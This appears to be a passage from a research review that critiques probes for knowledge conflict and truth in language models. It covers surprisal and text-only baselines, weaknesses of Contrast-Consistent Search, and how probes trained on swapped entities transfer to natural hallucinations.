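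Some definitions of stored knowledge tie it to probability. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) and *That's Deprecated! Understanding, Detecting, and Steering Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) both define it as the answer a model gives to the query alone. Tighidet and colleagues always take the most probable next token, so a passage conflicts with memory when it names something to which the model assigns a lower probability. Under this definition, a probe that reads only the fact's share of the surprisal does detect conflict. The finding would be of limited use, though, because anyone with access to the token probabilities could detect the conflict without a probe.

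For the claim about truth, all of the surprisal is a confound, including the part that comes from the fact. A misconception can be more probable than the truth even when the model can give the correct answer. The test by von Klinski and colleagues uses very probable false answers and shows how badly some probes fail in such cases.

### What published conflict probes report

The label for Zhao and colleagues' probe matches the conflict claim, but they reported neither baseline. Three other studies often appear beside theirs, and the labels in these studies differ more than the titles suggest. The three are Tighidet's paper, Bae's paper, and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026), which introduced the AttriWiki dataset. The scores in this last paper are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of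 precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the classifier flags).

| Study | Label | How the researchers made the prompts | Score | Text-only baseline | Surprisal-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighidet and colleagues | Model answers from the prompt or from memory | Replaced the model's own answer with one it found very improbable | About 80% accuracy | None | None |
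| Bae and colleagues | Described as the source of the answer, but apparently false or true statement | Asserted a false capital or Olympic winner, or the removal of a Python function | Up to 80.65% accuracy from questions to code | None | None |
| Boer and colleagues | Name comes from the passage or from memory | Removed a name the model knew, or left one it didn't know visible | Up to 0.96 macro-F1 | 0.65 to 0.68 | None in the main text |

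Tighidet and colleagues used prompts that contain a false statement and then an incomplete sentence on the same subject, such as "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, completed this one with "Amazon", so its label is "memory". For each fact, the false statements used the three answers to the same relation that were least probable under the model. They discarded prompts where the model gave neither answer and balanced the rest, which left about 3,000 per model.

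Every prompt contains an edited statement that contradicts the model's own answer, so the label, which concerns which source the model will use, can't support any of the three claims. Including an edited statement in every prompt also removes the simplest surprisal shortcut, since both classes contain very improbable names.

Surprisal could still predict the label. The probe did best at the last token of the relation, where the model predicts its answer. The model always outputs its most probable token, so comparing the probabilities of "Amazon" and "Microsoft" at that point would recover the label exactly if the two answers begin with different tokens. An accuracy of 80 percent is therefore no evidence of information beyond the output probabilities. The result does show that a linear probe can predict the label from the middle layers onwards, for relations, subjects and answers that were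 not in its training data.

The probe also did better than chance at the false name, before the model reached the incomplete sentence. A surprisal-only baseline would be more useful there. If a model has learned a lot about a subject, the false name may have higher surprisal, and the model may also be more likely to answer from memory later. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects were significantly more frequent in The Pile, a large text corpus, when the answer came from memory than when it came from the prompt. The subject's frequency alone might therefore predict the label.

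The control was a probe on the first token of the prompt, which scored about 50 percent for most of the models. This control doesn't rule out an effect of the subject's frequency, because most of a long name comes after its first token. In a prompt about the writer Lisa Appignanesi, the first token can't identify her. Giving a classifier the whole subject, or just its frequency, would be a stronger control.

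Bae and colleagues extend conflict probes to programming. They asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to solve a problem in Python, then told them that a function in their solution no longer existed. They also asked about capitals and Olympic winners after statements that contradicted the models' answers. Some of these statements could be true, since a capital can move and a later version of Python can drop a function, so the study concerns conflict more than truth.

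The paper describes the label as the source of the model's answer, but its numbers better fit a label for whether the statement is true or false. According to the appendix, 67 percent of the statements about capitals and Olympic winners are false. In all three models, the probe's accuracy at the earliest layer was between 66 and 67 percent, about what it would get by calling every statement false. Labels based on the models' answers would have varied much more across models, because after a plain false statement about a capital, the smallest model repeated the false capital 48 percent of the time and the largest 0.5 percent.

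If the label does mark statements as true or false, the data about capitals may contain a large leak. One part of the paper describes 870 false statements, made by giving each of 30 countries 29 wrong capitals. The probe's data contain 871 false statements about capitals and 237 true ones. If the false statements are nearly the same in both, about 207 of the true ones concern countries with no false statements. A classifier could then be right about 97 percent of the time by calling every statement about the 30 repeated countries false and all others true. The paper describes only an 80/20 split between training and test data, which wouldn't remove this shortcut. On code, the probes reached 100 percent in the middle layers of all three models, which is another reason to want a text-only baseline.

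The headline figure of 80.65 percent comes from a harder test, in which the researchers trained a probe on the questions and tested it on code. Word cues from capitals and athletes don't help there, so this result is the best evidence in the study for a general conflict signal. But it is the highest of 76 scores, one for each layer of the three models. It came from layer 20 of the largest model, where layers 19 and 21 reached 63 and 73 percent and accuracy outside layers 18 to 21 stayed close to 50. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one layer scored only 28 percent, meaning the probe usually gave the opposite of the correct label. Bae and colleagues conclude that these models do not strongly encode a general concept of conflict in linear form, though they see signs of one in the largest model.

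AttriWiki, from Boer and colleagues, contains no swaps or conflicts. The pipeline chooses a name from a Wikipedia passage and uses three kinds of prompt to test whether the model can supply it without the passage. If any prompt succeeds, the name counts as known, and GPT-4o-mini removes it from the passage so that the model has to recall it. If none succeeds, the name stays in the passage and another is removed. In both cases, the final prompt ends with a cue for the chosen name.

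This is the only one of the three studies with text-only baselines. Word counts reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.68, and a logistic regression on vectors from the encoder DeBERTa did about the same. The activation probe did much better, but the researchers trained both baselines on the passages alone, without the model's answers. The strongest text cue is whether the answer occurs in the passage, because only names the model read there do. A simple search for the answer in the prompt should recover nearly all the labels.

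Boer and colleagues tested this cue by placing the right answer in an unrelated text. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a small neural network's fell to 0.54, so both relied on the cue to some extent. The linear probe kept part of its performance, which suggests it also used something else. Surprisal is one candidate, because a name the model can copy from the prompt is usually easy to predict.

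None of these studies reports how well surprisal alone predicts its label. A single search of preprints from 2025 onwards also found no study that runs a surprisal-only baseline on swapped passages, but it could easily have missed one.

### Label-free methods

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses no labels, so it can't learn a shortcut from them, but it can still find one. In its usual form, it takes a yes/no question and makes two prompts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It first removes the obvious difference between them by standardising each group of activations φ separately:

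φ̃(x⁺) = [φ(x⁺) − μ⁺] / σ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = [φ(x⁻) − μ⁻] / σ⁻

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within each group. It then trains a probe p on the two-term loss described earlier, which is zero only when p gives 1 to one of the two prompts and 0 to the other.

Now take two passages in which surprise and truth disagree. Passage A gives Sliema as an example of a town in Malta, which is true but surprising. Passage B says that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which is false but unsurprising. After each comes the question "Is this passage correct?" and one of the two answers. The table shows what three possible probes would output:

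| The probe outputs 1 if | A, Yes | A, No | B, Yes | B, No | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The passage is surprising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "Yes" follows an unsurprising passage or "No" a surprising one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that uses surprise alone does badly because the passage is equally surprising whichever answer follows it. A probe that combines surprise with the answer has zero loss, as a truth probe does, but is wrong about both passages. Standardising doesn't remove this combination because it only removes what all the "Yes" prompts or all the "No" prompts have in common. On the passages about Germany and Taiwan, the two zero-loss probes would give identical outputs, so one couldn't tell them apart even with the correct labels.

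Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes/no feature h of a question q, a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has zero CCS loss. Using a version of the loss formula that corrects a bias towards low outputs, they also proved that any CCS probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary verdicts at the same loss, by reversing its outputs on the questions where one wants a different verdict.

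The proofs show that such probes exist but don't show that CCS will find them. A linear probe can use surprise this way only if the activations linearly encode the combination of surprise and answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tried several other features. They asked models whether film reviews were positive and added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each question. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS and two other label-free methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

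A more natural version added the opinion of a character, Alice, again at random, and the methods then predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude to companies, and nearly half of the CCS probes learned her view. If models combine even "Banana" with the answer in a way that CCS can find, they may well combine surprise with the answer in the same way.

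Those failures were easy to notice because the added words and opinions had nothing to do with the correct answer. In a swapped dataset, surprise predicts the label, so a method that found only surprise would still score well. Adapting Farquhar and colleagues' design, a dataset builder could include equal numbers of passages for each of the four combinations of truth and probability, run the label-free method on all of them, and report one accuracy for truth and another for surprise. Canavan and colleagues applied the same principle to maths problems by adding features uncorrelated with correctness. An indication that the solution agreed with the user's opinion reduced accuracy a lot, while the tense of a sentence barely affected it. The effect of surprise in such a test is unknown.

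### The floor for label-free methods

The usual baseline of 50 percent accuracy is too low for CCS. The method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so researchers reverse all its predictions if accuracy is below 50 percent. A probe that is right 20 percent of the time then counts as 80 percent accurate. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) applied the same rule to untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75 percent on some easy datasets. In a reply, one of the researchers behind CCS pointed out that going from 75 to 95 percent still cuts the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do so well for most models and datasets.

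Roger also found that high accuracy doesn't single out one direction. After training a CCS probe, he trained another that had to be perpendicular to it, and so on for 20 rounds. Average accuracy dropped only slightly. For the UnifiedQA model, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92 to 91 percent, while removing the difference between the average true and average false activations lowered it to about 50 percent. CCS therefore finds one of many directions that partly overlap with the difference between the classes, and its objective doesn't ensure that this direction represents the model's belief.

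A random-probe baseline is just as easy to run on swapped passages. A high score would mean that the original and altered versions differ strongly in many directions, so even a weak label-free method could separate them. A low score wouldn't rule out a surprisal shortcut, which might lie in a single direction that random probes mostly miss.

### From edited errors to natural ones

Researchers sometimes want a probe trained on swapped names to detect errors that models make on their own. This needs a separate test, because a model usually gives its own errors a fairly high probability. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind with Llama-2-13b in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* The model had to summarise news, reply in a conversation using a given fact, or describe a restaurant from a list of attributes. Annotators marked the parts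 of its responses that the source didn't support.

For comparison, the researchers used edited errors. For news, these were human summaries that other researchers had altered by hand. For the other two tasks, the researchers left a correct response unchanged and altered the source, so that the two no longer agreed. This resembles entity substitution, although it also included changed verbs and deleted attributes. The table gives F1 scores for finding responses with at least one natural error:

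| Method | News | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Average log probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Probe trained on edited errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Probe trained on natural errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The scores for random guessing look high because F1 depends on how common errors are. Flagging every response gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share h of responses with errors, so

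F1 = 2h / (1 + h)

About 70 percent of the conversational responses contained an error, so labeling every response as an error scores 0.82. Compared with this kind of baseline, the probe trained on edited errors learned almost nothing useful for conversations or restaurants. It did better on news, but barely beat average log probability, which is effectively a surprisal-only baseline. Probes trained and tested on edited errors reached 0.86 to 0.99.

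The drop means that a score on edited text can't substitute for one on natural errors, but it doesn't show that these probes relied on surprisal. The edited training data for news were smaller, and the researchers note that their annotation instructions differed from those used for the edited summaries. Hand-made errors may also differ in kind from natural ones.

Llama-2 is old, but later results are similar. In *PARALLAX*, a detector trained only on swapped entities scored close to chance on natural errors. The probes that Servedio and colleagues tested on Llama's own quiz answers did little better, even though they had been trained on such answers. To claim that a probe detects natural errors, a builder should therefore collect such errors from the model under study, label them by hand, and run the surprisal-only baseline on them too.
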